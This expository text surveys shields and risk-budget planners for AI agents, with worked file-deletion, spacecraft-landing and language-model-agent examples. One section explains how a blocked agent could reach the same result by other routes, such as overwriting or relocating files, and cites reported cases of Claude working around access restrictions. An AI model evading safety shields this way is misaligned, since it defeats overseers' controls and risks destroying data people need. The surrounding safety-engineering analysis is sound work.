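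The threshold also limits risk when the policy changes. Under soft suppression, a base policy that deleted 99% of the time instead of 90% pushed the risk far above the budget. With the shield, even a policy that always tries to delete has a risk of 7.7% on these requests. Training cannot raise the risk above that level as long as the probabilities are right and the agent can act only through the shield.

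In this example the exact threshold hardly matters, because any value from 0.1% to just below 2% gives the same result. Real risks rarely fall into two such separate groups, so a tiny difference in estimated risk can decide whether an action is allowed. If all 100 requests had a risk of 0.99%, the agent could delete every file, with a whole-run risk of about 63%, but it could delete none if each had a risk of 1.01%.

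The threshold also doesn't account for the size of the gain. It would block a deletion worth 1,000 units at a risk of 1.01% but permit one worth almost nothing at 0.99%. Nor does it account for how much risk the agent has already taken, which shields with a budget are meant to do.

A defender of a fixed threshold can accept that it is somewhat arbitrary and still prefer it. It produces the same decision in the same situation every time, so an auditor can test it case by case without knowing anything about the policy. Small errors in the danger estimates also change the decision only for actions near the threshold.

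### When every action is blocked

A fixed threshold can also produce a deadlock. Suppose the archive is almost full, so archiving a file has a 1.5% chance of overwriting another file that somebody needs. For a doubtful file, both options then exceed the 1% threshold, so the shield blocks both.

A file-clearing agent can usually stop and wait for a person if waiting is safe, but a spacecraft that is already descending cannot. When an agent cannot wait, the designer must specify a fallback in advance. Jansen and colleagues suggest taking the action with the lowest risk, which in the file-clearing example is archiving, at 1.5%. This fallback is sensible but exceeds the 1% limit, so the threshold caps the risk of each action only while at least one permitted action remains.

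Logical shields avoid this problem by never letting the agent enter a state in which it could run out of permitted actions. A fixed-threshold shield that evaluates each action separately lacks this protection.

### Shields that use learned models

Jansen and colleagues' method needs a model small enough for exact calculation. Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, replace that model with a world model, a neural network that learns to predict what will happen next. At each step, their system simulates many short futures and counts how many contain a violation. If the estimated risk is above a threshold, a backup policy trained only to avoid violations takes over. The simulated futures follow the agent's own policy, so the estimate reflects what the agent would probably do, whereas Jansen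 and colleagues assume that later choices will be the safest available.

Sampling gives only an estimate of the risk. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that, if the world model is accurate enough, the estimate is within ε of the true risk with probability 1 − η when the number of simulated futures is at least

(2 / ε²) × ln(2 / η)

For an error of at most 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, the formula gives 738 simulations. Enforcing a 1% threshold requires much more precision. Limiting the error to half a percentage point would take about 295,000 simulations by the same formula, so this method requires a lot of computation when the failures that matter are rare.

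They tested the method on three simulated navigation tasks with image inputs. The comparison agent used the same kind of world model but had an adjustable penalty for violations instead of a shield. Depending on the task and the version of the method, the shielded agents committed 41% to 63% fewer violations during training and earned 5% to 48% less reward. Even the best result included more than 9,000 violations in a million steps. This kind of shield cannot detect a danger until its world model has learned to predict it.

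The shield also made the main and backup policies compete for control. The main policy kept heading for its goal through a hazard while the backup policy kept braking, so the agent did not take the safe route around. Goodall and Belardinelli dealt with this by giving the main policy safety information during training. One of their three methods adapts the reweighting approach of Yang and colleagues. Soft suppression can therefore complement a hard shield by teaching the policy to propose fewer dangerous actions, while the shield blocks those that remain.

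### Thresholds for language-model agents

*PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) applies a risk threshold to agents controlled by large language models. In one of its examples, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The robot might turn on the stove, go to the front door and then help carry in the groceries. Each action is harmless in itself, so a rule that checks only the current step would trigger too late.

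ProbGuard reduces the situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. Each possible combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard then counts how often each state follows another in recorded runs. In one example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of them, a probability of about 17%. ProbGuard also adds 1 to the count of every physically possible transition, so that one missing from the recordings does not get a probability of zero.

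The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. As the agent runs, a model checker uses the chain to calculate the probability that the rest of the run will stay safe. ProbGuard intervenes if this probability falls below a threshold θ, so with θ = 0.9 it intervenes when the predicted risk of a violation is above 10%. It can either stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt. Only stopping the agent is a hard shield, because the agent can ignore a warning.

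Wang and colleagues tested both options on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, using 30 recorded runs to build the model for each task:

| Intervention | Predicted risk that triggers it | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | above 70% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | above 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | above 30% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
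| Stop | above 10% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | above 10% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

At the strictest setting, stopping the agent prevented 94% of the unsafe runs but lost 82% of the completed tasks. Warnings at the same threshold prevented 65% of the unsafe runs and lost only about 20% of the completed tasks. Much of the loss from stopping occurs because it ends the whole task, even though there may be a safer way to finish it. The deletion agent's shield disrupts the task less because it blocks a single action and leaves archiving available.

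In a second set of tests, ProbGuard monitored the self-driving software Apollo in a simulator. It warned before every violation, up to 15.8 seconds ahead at θ = 0.3, and raised no false alarms at that setting. At θ = 0.5 it raised false alarms in 75% of safe scenarios, and at θ = 0.7 in all of them.

These thresholds correspond to predicted risks of 10% to 70%, far above the 1% limit in the deletion example. Thirty runs are too few to measure small risks reliably. According to Wang and colleagues, a formal guarantee for the household models would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs, and would still allow an error of 10 percentage points. Their results support using ProbGuard to give early warning of fairly likely failures, but not yet to enforce a tight limit on rare ones.

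Other systems screen individual tool calls, the commands through which a language model acts on other software. *FINHARNESS* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for financial agents, whose tools include irreversible ones such as money transfers. It scores each call before the call runs, and a language model then decides whether to block it. In a benchmark with 107 attacks and 107 legitimate cases, this reduced the success rate of attacks from 38.3% to 15.0%, while approvals of legitimate requests fell only from 41.1% to 39.3%. Two stricter guards reduced the success rate of attacks to below 3% but approved just 8.4% of legitimate requests. Running the check after each call raised approvals to 46.7%, but that was too late to stop a transfer.

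### Blocked agents and other routes

Blocking an action does not remove the agent's reason for taking it, so a capable agent may look for another way to get the same result. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases, with minimal real-world impact, in which the company's model Claude worked around restrictions on what it could access. If a shield blocks only the delete command, the deletion agent could overwrite a file with an empty one, or move it to a folder that another program clears every night. The agent could do this without intending to evade the shield, because training that rewards free disk space will reinforce any method of freeing it that the shield doesn't block.

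Supporters of shields can reply that the rule should cover effects as well as named actions. The water-tank specification does this by limiting the water level, so it applies to anything that could raise it. For the deletion agent, the equivalent rule would require at least one copy of every needed file to survive. The shield would have to estimate the risk of breaking that rule for every command that can change the disk.

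This makes the shield harder to build, since it must predict the results of commands its designer may never have considered. Designers can make the task easier by putting the shield in the storage system, which every file change must pass through, instead of in the agent's list of commands. The shield then has fewer kinds of operation to evaluate, although it must still estimate accurately which files somebody will need.

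## The case for optimising within a total risk budget

When a threshold applies only to single actions, the risk over the whole run still depends on how many risky actions the agent takes. In chance-constrained planning, the people responsible for a mission instead set the probability of failure they can accept for the whole run, and a planner finds the policy with the best expected result among those that stay within that limit.

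Space missions set such limits before computers could plan with them. Before the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity entered the atmosphere, ground operators compared each spacecraft's probability of landing safely with a threshold to decide whether to correct its course. The threshold was 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity. In *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*, Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2014) propose that spacecraft make such decisions on board. The rover Curiosity's descent in 2012 took 7 minutes, and a radio signal took 14 minutes to travel between Mars and Earth, so nobody on the ground could intervene.

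### Stating a limit instead of a penalty

Let π be a policy, R(π) its whole-run risk and Δ the risk budget, which the first section wrote as ε. The planner has to solve

minimise E[total cost of following π] subject to R(π) ≤ Δ

The cost can be fuel, time or distance. The same form covers problems where the goal is to maximise a reward, because maximising it is the same as minimising its negative.

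The main argument for a total risk budget is that people find it easier to state an acceptable probability of failure than a penalty for failure. Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, give the example of a robot submarine that maps the seafloor. To set a penalty for losing it, its operators would have to compare the value of a scientific discovery with the value of the vehicle, and their figure would be largely arbitrary.

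The risk limit usually has to be above zero. Engineers often model wind and currents with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, which has no maximum, so a strong enough gust or current could always push a vehicle into an obstacle. Lamarre, Malhotra and Kelly (2024), in *Safe Mission-Level Path Planning for Exploration of Lunar Shadowed Regions*, make a similar point about a solar-powered rover in a dark lunar crater. However large its battery, there is a small chance that repeated faults will keep it in the shade until its power runs out.

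The limit also covers the whole run. In *Iterative Risk Allocation*, Ono and Williams argue that operators find this more natural than a separate limit for each moment.

A user can also set separate budgets for different kinds of failure. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2013) gives the example of a passenger in a small automated aircraft who wants to fly from Provincetown to Bedford by way of a scenic area. The passenger accepts a 1% chance of missing part of the itinerary, but only a 0.0001% chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone.

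### Replacing the joint limit with a sum

The joint constraint is awkward to plan with because the standard methods for planning over many steps need a quantity that adds up from step to step, as fuel use does. The probability of at least one failure does not add up this way, because a run with two failures still counts as one failed run.

Boole's inequality gets around the problem. Let I_k equal 1 if the run is in a failure state at step k, and 0 otherwise. If a run never fails, the sum I₁ + I₂ + … + I_H is 0. If it fails at least once, the sum is at least 1. In every run, therefore,

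(1 if the run ever fails, otherwise 0) ≤ I₁ + I₂ + … + I_H

Averaging both sides over all possible runs turns each term into a probability:

P(at least one failure) ≤ P(failure at step 1) + … + P(failure at step H)

A planner that keeps the right-hand side at or below Δ also keeps the whole-run risk at or below Δ, whether or not failures are independent. The sum can overstate this risk because it counts a run once for every step in failure. The difference is slight when the budget is small and failures are independent. In that case, if the step risks add up to 1%, the true risk is at least 0.995%.

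An agent often chooses its next action after seeing how the earlier ones turned out, so the risk of each step may not be known in advance. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) proves that the bound still holds. The paper is about language-model agents that create other agents, some of which receive permission to send data or deploy code. The risks of all approved actions can be added up even if the failures depend on one another, provided that each risk estimate accounts for everything that led the system to choose that action.

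Planners can also avoid the approximation by enlarging the state, for example with the binary variable from the first section that records whether the run has failed. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) uses an enlarged state for a different reason, to prevent policies that make failures more likely when the penalty is small. Boole's inequality is still a standard tool in control engineering because it turns one difficult constraint into many simple ones.

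### Spending risk where it helps most

Once the constraint is a sum, the planner can divide the budget among the steps. It gives step k an allowance δ_k and requires

P(failure at step k) ≤ δ_k for every k, with δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_H ≤ Δ

Some earlier methods allowed the same risk at every step. Ono and Williams instead look for the way of dividing a limited total risk among the steps that gives the best plan. They call this risk allocation. In one of their examples, a racing driver may have at most a 0.1% chance of crashing during the whole race. Driving close to the wall shortens the route at corners but not on straights, so a good driver accepts more risk at the corners and leaves a wide margin everywhere else.

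Optimising within a total risk budget works well partly because the required safety margin grows slowly as the allowed risk shrinks. Suppose a vehicle's position has a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 10 metres. To keep the probability of crossing a boundary at or below δ, its planned path must stay at least 10 × Φ⁻¹(1 − δ) metres away, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With a 5% budget over 20 steps, equal allowances of 0.25% each require a margin of 28.1 metres throughout. If one critical step receives 4% and the other 19 steps share the remaining 1% equally, the critical margin shrinks to 17.5 metres and the others grow to only 32.8 metres. Where the vehicle is far from any obstacle, the extra 4.7 metres do not affect its path.

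Ono and Williams find a good allocation by repeated adjustment:

1. Give every step an equal share of the budget.
2. Calculate the safety margins and plan the best path that respects them.
3. Find the steps where the path stays clear of the margin. These steps use less risk than their allowance, so reduce the allowance towards the risk they actually take.
4. Divide the risk this frees among the steps where the path touches the margin, which lets the path move closer to the obstacle there.
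5. Plan again, and stop when the result barely improves.

No round can make the plan worse, because the old path still satisfies the new margins, but the method may stop before reaching the best allocation. In *Iterative Risk Allocation*, Ono and Williams prove that the allocation problem is convex for linear systems with Gaussian disturbances and a convex cost, as long as the budget is no more than 50%. Convexity means that any local optimum is also the best overall, so slower standard methods can find the best allocation.

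The adjustment method was tested on a simulated submarine in Monterey Bay, using real seafloor data. The submarine had to stay as close to the bottom as possible with at most a 5% chance of hitting it over 20 steps. An older method, which divided the risk evenly and used a very cautious bound, scored 99.3 for average height above the seafloor, where lower is better. The adjustment method scored 55.2 and stayed within the limit, using much of its risk budget at the top of an underwater mountain. A third method, based on random samples, scored 51.1 but broke the limit, with an 8.5% risk of collision. It also took 481 seconds to plan 100 seconds of travel, compared with about 4 seconds for the adjustment method.

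More recent work also adjusts how strongly the vehicle corrects its course after a disturbance. Stronger corrections keep it closer to the planned path, which reduces the risk at each step but uses more control effort. In *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, Marques Barbosa and Löfberg (2026) choose the risk allocation together with one of 125 prepared correction rules. In a simulation with one obstacle, their fastest version averaged about 0.35 seconds per decision, while trying all the rules one by one took 224 seconds. This speed makes it much more practical to reallocate risk while a vehicle is moving.

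### Finding the price of failure

The submarine planner produces one sequence of controls. Ono, Pavone and colleagues instead compute a policy, which specifies an action for every state at every step. A spacecraft can store this policy as a table and look up its next action, so it needs little computing power during the descent.

They first apply Boole's inequality, so that the constraint becomes a limit on the expected number of steps spent in failure. The algorithm then has five stages:

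1. **Check the cheapest policy.** Find the policy with the lowest expected cost, ignoring failure. If its risk is already within Δ, use it.
2. **Compute the lowest achievable risk.** Find the policy that minimises the expected number of failures, ignoring cost. If even this exceeds Δ, report that no policy meets the constraint.
3. **Put a price λ on failure.** Add λ to the cost of every step spent in a failure state.
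4. **Solve by backward recursion.** Find the best policy for this price, starting from the last step and working back to the first.
5. **Adjust the price.** Raise λ if the policy's risk is above Δ and lower it if the risk is below Δ. Repeat the fourth stage until the price is accurate enough.

Backward recursion, also called dynamic programming, works because the best action now depends only on its immediate cost and on the best that the agent can do afterwards. Let g_k(s, a) be the ordinary cost of action a in state s at step k, and let I_k(s) be 1 if s is a failure state and 0 otherwise. The lowest expected cost from step k onward is

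J_k(s) = minimum over a of { g_k(s, a) + λ I_k(s) + E[J_{k+1}(s′)] }

At the last step nothing follows, so J is just the final cost plus λ if the run has ended in failure. The computer fills in these values for every state, then uses them to calculate the values one step earlier, and so on back to the start. A second recursion gives the risk of the resulting policy:

r_k(s) = I_k(s) + E[r_{k+1}(s′)]

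Here s′ is the state that follows when the agent takes the action the policy has chosen.

Raising λ never increases the risk, so the search can bracket the right value between a lower one whose policy breaks the limit and a higher one whose policy respects it. Each round tests a value in between and moves one end of the range. The search usually takes 10 to 30 rounds, each requiring a complete backward recursion. The algorithm returns the policy for the higher value, so its answer always respects the limit. It does not mix policies at random, although *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) notes that the best policy under a joint chance constraint may in general be random and depend on past events.

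The method also gives a limit on how much better any other policy could be. Let C(π) be the expected cost of a policy π and r(π) its expected number of failures. The policy π_λ minimises C + λr, so for every other policy π,

C(π_λ) + λ r(π_λ) ≤ C(π) + λ r(π)

If π respects the limit, then r(π) ≤ Δ. Substituting and rearranging gives

C(π_λ) − C(π) ≤ λ (Δ − r(π_λ))

The loss is therefore at most the unused part of the budget multiplied by the penalty per unit of risk. If the policy uses the budget exactly, no other policy that keeps the summed risk within the budget can perform better.

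### How the price differs from a fixed penalty

Each round of this algorithm plans with a fixed penalty λ, but the designer chooses the risk limit Δ, and the algorithm searches for a λ that keeps the risk within it. If the terrain becomes rockier, the algorithm finds a new λ that meets the same limit, whereas with a fixed λ the level of risk would change.

The penalty per failure also determines when a risk is worth taking in each part of a plan. If the penalty is 50 units, an action with a 1% chance of failure must gain at least 0.5 units, and one with a 2% chance must gain at least 1. Unlike a fixed 1% threshold, this rule accounts for the size of the gain. The agent would make a deletion worth 1,000 units at a 1.01% risk of failure but skip a nearly worthless one at 0.99%.

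Wang derives a similar rule for groups of language-model agents. If each extra grant of authority adds less value per unit of risk than the one before, an agent should keep granting authority until the extra value falls below the price. Each agent can apply the rule alone if it knows the prices of risk and computing time and the expected value of the work that follows. Wang's calculations and simulations are synthetic, so they don't show how well such prices would work with deployed agents.

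### Choosing a landing site on Mars

Ono, Pavone and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated Mars landing with real terrain data from the East Margaritifer site. The lander can correct its course three times, by up to 3,000 metres during atmospheric entry, 20 metres during powered descent and 6 metres in a final manoeuvre to avoid hazards. A random error follows each correction. The landing fails if the spacecraft comes down on a steep slope or an obstacle such as a rock.

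The map is a square 2 kilometres on each side, divided into cells of one metre, so there are four million possible states at each step. The cost is the distance the rover must drive after landing to visit a required number of nine scientific sites, labelled A to I. The results for three risk limits were:

| Risk limit Δ | Risk of the chosen policy | Price λ | Expected driving distance | Landing target |
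|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.990% | 725.2 m | 637.81 m | near site D |
| 0.1% | 0.016% | 801.0 m | 644.82 m | near site E |
| 0.01% | 0.0094% | 910.5 m | 645.54 m | near site E |

Tightening the limit from 1% to 0.1% adds about 7 metres to the expected drive, and tightening it again to 0.01% adds less than a metre. This is a strong practical argument for the method. A mission team can see how much driving each level of safety adds before choosing one, and here a hundredfold stricter limit makes the expected drive only 1.2% longer.

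It would also be hard to choose a suitable penalty directly. With a penalty of 725 metres of driving for losing the Mars lander, the policy uses almost all of a 1% risk budget on this particular terrain, but nobody would arrive at that figure by judging what the lander is worth.

Under the 0.1% limit, the policy uses less than a sixth of its risk budget because the best target switches abruptly from one site to another as the risk penalty rises. Landing near D means a shorter drive through an area with more obstacles, while landing near E means a longer drive over safer ground. The target stays near D until the penalty reaches about 800 metres, when E becomes the better choice. The risk then jumps from above 0.1% to 0.016%. No penalty gives a risk of exactly 0.1%, so the algorithm selects the safer policy.

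A policy that used more of the budget might need less driving, but the bound limits the saving to 801 × 0.00084 ≈ 0.67 metres, where 0.00084 is the unspent budget (0.1% − 0.016% = 0.084%). In a simpler version with only the first correction, the researchers could find the exact optimum by trying all four million targets. Over 100 random arrangements of the scientific sites, the loss never exceeded the bound, and the algorithm found the exact optimum in 24 of them.

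They also used the method to compare mission designs at a fixed level of risk. In a simulated Moon landing with a 10% risk limit, allowing 100 days for the journey instead of 10 made a steeper approach possible. This shrank the area where the lander might come down and reduced the expected drive from 676.5 to 648.5 metres.

### Planning for larger problems

The algorithm repeatedly calculates a value for every state, so it slows down as the number of states grows. The Mars problem took about three minutes on an ordinary computer of the time. A planner may also need to track the time, the battery level and the tasks already completed, and these extra variables make the problem harder.

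Lamarre and colleagues faced this difficulty with their lunar rover, which had to visit up to five places in and around a dark crater and then reach a sunny spot to recharge. Faults occurred once every 5 kilometres on average, and each one stopped the rover for 10 hours. A conventional planner that ignored faults produced a route on which the estimated probability of losing the rover reached 23%. With a 2% limit, their planner found a route on which that probability never exceeded 1.7%. This route was about half a kilometre longer and took roughly two more hours.

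Their planner saves time by preparing one main route and a separate policy for reaching safety after a fault. When a fault occurs, it looks for a new route that still meets the limit, and heads for safety if there is none. They compared it with the algorithm of Ono, Pavone and colleagues over 10,000 simulated journeys. The older algorithm had to cover almost seven million states and took about two hours to produce its policy, while the new planner needed half an hour for its first plan. Both stayed within the 2% limit, and their average scores, which roughly count the places visited, were almost equal, at 2.79 for the older algorithm and 2.77 for the new planner.

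### The deletion agent with a 10% budget

The deletion agent's planning problem is small enough to solve by hand. Every deletion gains 1, so the planner should choose the least risky ones first. The 80 routine deletions use 80 × 0.1% = 8% of the budget. The remaining 2% pays for exactly one doubtful deletion:

80 × 0.1% + 1 × 2% = 10%

The agent therefore makes 81 deletions and archives the other 19 files. Because the failures are independent, the true whole-run risk is 1 − 0.999^80 × 0.98 ≈ 9.5%. A second doubtful deletion would raise it to 11.3%, which is over budget, so using the exact risk instead of Boole's inequality would not allow any more deletions here.

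A search over penalties on risk alone would stop at 80 deletions. As in the Mars example, the risk jumps past the limit, with the sum of the step risks falling from 48% to 8% as the penalty passes 50. The loss is at most 50 × (10% − 8%) = 1 deletion, which is exactly the number missing. At a penalty of exactly 50, the agent is indifferent about deleting doubtful files, so the planner can recover the missing deletion by deleting one of them and leaving the rest.

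The 1% threshold in the previous section allowed 80 deletions, so the budget adds only one more. The advantage grows when circumstances change. If the owner cuts the budget to 5%, the planner makes 50 routine deletions, for a true risk of 4.9%. A 1% threshold would still allow all 80, for a true risk of 7.7%. A threshold low enough to block one routine deletion would block them all.

The planner also does better when the gains differ. Suppose two of the doubtful files are large enough that deleting each gains 30. That is 15 per percentage point of risk, compared with 10 for a routine file. Under the 10% budget, the planner deletes both large files and 60 routine ones, gaining 120 at a true risk of about 9.6%. The 1% threshold blocks both large files, so the total gain is 80.

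These decisions can look odd in isolation. In the original example, the agent deletes one doubtful file and archives 19 others with the same risk and gain. In the example with large files, it archives 20 routine files while deleting two that are far more dangerous. An auditor who sees only one request can't tell whether the agent handled it correctly, because the right choice depends on the rest of the plan. A fixed threshold is easier to check in this respect.

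The calculation also relies on knowing all 100 requests in advance. If they arrive one at a time, the planner needs at least a forecast of the remaining ones. Deleting the first doubtful file uses as much of the budget as 20 routine deletions, and without a forecast the agent can't tell whether it will need that part of the budget later.

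## The case for a shield that tracks the remaining budget

A shield can enforce a total risk budget if the agent's state includes how much of the budget remains. The shield blocks any action whose risk exceeds that amount. The policy also receives the amount as input, so it can learn when to use the budget and when to save it.

### Updating the budget after a risky action

Let b be the remaining budget, the highest acceptable probability that the rest of the run contains a failure. Suppose the agent takes an action that fails with probability r, and let x be the risk it takes afterwards if it survives. The run fails either at this action or at some later point:

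total risk = r + (1 − r) × x

Keeping this total at or below b requires

x ≤ (b − r) / (1 − r)

The right-hand side is the new budget. If the deletion agent starts with a budget of 10% and survives a deletion with a 2% risk, it has 0.08 / 0.98 ≈ 8.2% left. *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with larger numbers, in which an agent with a limit of 60% survives an action with a 50% risk and has (0.6 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 20% left.

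Simple subtraction would leave the deletion agent 8.0%. The exact rule leaves 8.2% because the agent can use the new budget only in the 98% of runs that survive the first deletion. An 8.2% risk in those runs is a risk of about 8% across all runs.

A risk still counts against the budget after the agent survives it, because the owner's limit covers all the runs that could have happened, including those that failed at the first action. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Planning on a (Risk) Budget*, illustrate this with a racetrack that has two sharp curves. Driving fast carries a 10% chance of crashing at each curve, driving slowly carries none, and the limit for the whole track is 10%. A planner that restores the full limit after the first curve will drive fast at both. Out of 1,000 races, 100 will then end at the first curve and 90 at the second, a total risk of 19%. Under the update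 rule, driving fast at the first curve uses the whole budget, so the driver has to take the second one slowly.

The deletion agent may not learn for months whether somebody needed a deleted file, but it can still apply the rule by assuming that nothing has failed so far. Later choices can't undo a failure that has already happened, so they affect the whole-run risk only if nothing has failed yet.

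### Requests that arrive one at a time

Suppose a budget shield controls a policy that always tries to delete. The shield allows a deletion whenever its risk is no larger than the remaining budget. The result depends heavily on the order of the requests:

| Order of requests | Routine deletions | Doubtful deletions | Total gain | Whole-run risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine files first | 80 | 1 | 81 | 9.54% |
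| Doubtful files first | 4 | 5 | 9 | 9.97% |

The shield respects the 10% limit in both cases, but in the second the policy uses nearly the whole budget on the first five files. A 1% threshold would have gained 80 in either order. Tracking the budget therefore controls the risk but doesn't ensure that the agent uses the budget well. To do that, the policy has to learn how many later deletions each doubtful one rules out. A designer can also combine a threshold with a budget.

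Comparing r with b is enough only if a risk-free option will always exist. In the nearly full archive from the section on thresholds, archiving a file carries a 1.5% risk. If two doubtful files remain and the budget is 3%, the agent can archive both within the budget, at a total risk of 2.98%. Deleting the first would leave a budget of about 1.0%, too little to archive or delete the second. The shield must therefore block the first deletion, even though its 2% risk is within the budget. In general, the budget must never fall below the lowest risk the agent can still achieve.

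### Planners that search forward with execution risk

Planning researchers use the term execution risk for the probability that the rest of a run fails, given everything that has happened so far. Ayton and Williams (2018), in *Vulcan*, write it as

er(now) = r + sum over safe next states s′ of P(s′) × er(s′)

This is the earlier equation for total risk, extended to several possible next states.

The RAO* algorithm (Santana, Thiébaux and Williams, 2016) uses execution risk to plan for agents that cannot fully observe their surroundings. It finds the best deterministic policy for a fixed number of steps. According to *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), it starts from the agent's belief about its current state and gradually builds a graph of possible futures. An estimate of the achievable reward guides the search towards promising branches. A second estimate, which never overstates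 the execution risk, lets the planner discard branches that are certain to exceed the risk limit.

*Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022) points out that a branch can pass this test and still be too dangerous, because the risk estimate is optimistic. This matters most when the agent has to act before the search is complete. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018) gives an example with a risk limit of 2/3. If RAO* stops early and counts the risk of an unexplored branch as zero, it can choose a plan whose true risk is 3/4.

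Vulcan tests each possible history separately, so it doesn't have to reason about the whole plan at once. A history passes if (1 − S) / S is within the limit, where S is the probability of surviving every action in that history. Ayton and Williams prove that a plan respects the overall limit if all its safe histories pass. The test is stricter than necessary. The deletion agent's best plan has a risk of 9.5%, but its (1 − S) / S is 0.095 / 0.905 ≈ 10.5%, so Vulcan would reject it and choose a plan with 80 deletions instead of 81.

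This small loss lets Vulcan search much larger problems. One test was a game with three gambling machines, each with a small chance of breaking down and ending the game. With ten plays and a 1.25% risk limit, RAO* took 3,516 seconds to find the best policy. Vulcan reliably produced a complete policy within 310 seconds, with an average reward 1.2% below the optimum. For games of up to seven plays, RAO* was about twice as fast as Vulcan. Vulcan has its own problem when stopped early, because an unfinished policy stays within the risk limit only for the histories Vulcan has explored.

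Vulcan also lets the risk limit rise with the expected reward. Ayton and Williams argue that mission designers would accept more danger only for a much more valuable mission. In a simulation with about 35 trillion possible histories, Vulcan took three minutes to plan for a vehicle collecting samples near obstacles. The vehicle went through a narrow gap when its earlier measurements were promising enough, and otherwise turned away.

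RAlph, a planner by Brázdil and colleagues, learns to predict future reward and risk, searches ahead from the current state, and recalculates its risk limit after every move. In a maze with about 6.5 million states and a 10% limit, it failed in 6.2% of test runs. In a smaller maze with the same limit, an earlier planner failed in about 65% of runs because it could not search far enough in the time available. Because RAlph relies on learned predictions, it has no formal guarantee of staying within the limit. If it finds no plan within the limit, it raises the limit to its estimate of the lowest achievable risk.

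### Dividing the budget among possible next states

In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) build a shield with a formal guarantee. They first calculate, for every state s, the lowest achievable probability β(s) of ever reaching an unsafe state. The usual method approaches this value from below, which could understate the danger, so they use a method that gives a reliable upper bound.

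They then pair each state with a "safety level" q, which is the remaining risk budget. At each step, the agent chooses an action, or a random mix of two, and assigns a safety level to every possible next state. Its choice must meet two conditions:

- The average of the next levels, weighted by the probability of each state, is at most q.
- No state receives a level below its own β(s).

An unsafe state has β(s) = 1, so its level is always 1. With one unsafe and one safe outcome, the first condition becomes r × 1 + (1 − r) × b′ ≤ b, which is the update rule again.

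When several outcomes are safe, the agent can save its budget for the ones where risk is most useful. Suppose it has 5% left, and the next batch of files is equally likely to come from a valuable project or a folder of old screenshots. It can assign 10% to the project and nothing to the screenshots, because the average is still 5%. A budget that depended only on past actions would be 5% in both cases.

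Jansen and colleagues assume that an agent using their shield will make safe choices later. The second condition enforces this, because an agent whose safety level has fallen to β(s) can take only the safest actions. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the whole-run risk stays within the limit for any policy that acts through the shield and bases its choices on the current state and safety level. This includes an untrained policy, so the guarantee covers training as well as use. They also prove that, if the values of β are exact, the best shielded policy is the best of all policies that stay within the limit.

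These proofs require a finite number of states and known probabilities for everything that affects safety. The rewards can be unknown, and the safety model can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety. In a Pac-Man game, leaving out the coins reduced an enormous problem to about 100,000 states.

In tests with PPO in six environments, with limits between 0.1% and 5%, the shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training. In the four grid worlds it also earned the maximum reward of 1 or close to it. Two of these required it to get past a field of lava with at most a 1% chance of falling in. It learned these tasks much more slowly than unshielded PPO, which took the direct route. Two common algorithms for learning under constraints, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, appeared to learn the limits but did not reach a good reward in every task.

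### Mixing in the safest action

A designer often doesn't know the probabilities that this shield needs. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) replaces them with a cost critic, a neural network that learns to estimate the lowest total future cost achievable after each action. The method, ProSh, limits the expected cumulative cost instead of the probability of failure. The two limits coincide only for certain costs (see the first section).

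Let x be the remaining budget. Leaving out discounting, ProSh works as follows:

1. The policy proposes a probability for each action and a budget for what follows it.
2. The shield raises any proposed budget that is below the critic's estimate of the lowest achievable cost.
3. It averages these budgets, weighted by the action probabilities. If the average t is at most x, the proposal stands.
4. If t is above x, the shield gives extra probability λ to the action with the lowest estimated cost q and scales down the whole proposal to make room:

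λ = (t − x) / (t − q)

For example, if the policy's proposal has an expected cost of 0.8, the remaining budget is 0.5, and the safest action has an expected cost of 0.2, then λ = (0.5 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.5. The agent follows the proposal half the time and takes the safest action otherwise, which lowers the expected cost to 0.5. If even the safest action's expected cost exceeds the remaining budget, the agent always takes that action.

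ProSh therefore changes probabilities, as soft suppression does, but the remaining budget determines the size of the change.

A small example in the paper shows why this mixing can be useful. The agent makes one choice, with a cost limit of 0.5. The risky action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, while the safe action has a reward and cost of 0. The best permitted policy takes each action half the time, so its expected reward and expected cost are both 0.5. If the agent's policy proposes only the risky action, t = 1 and q = 0, so ProSh sets λ to 0.5 and produces the best permitted policy.

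A classic shield would block the risky action because the action's cost is above the limit. Sauté RL, a method Sootla and colleagues introduced in 2022, would block it too. Sauté RL also adds the remaining budget to the state, but it subtracts the costs that actually occur and requires every run to stay within the limit. A run with the risky action has a cost of 1, so the agent can never take that action and gets no reward.

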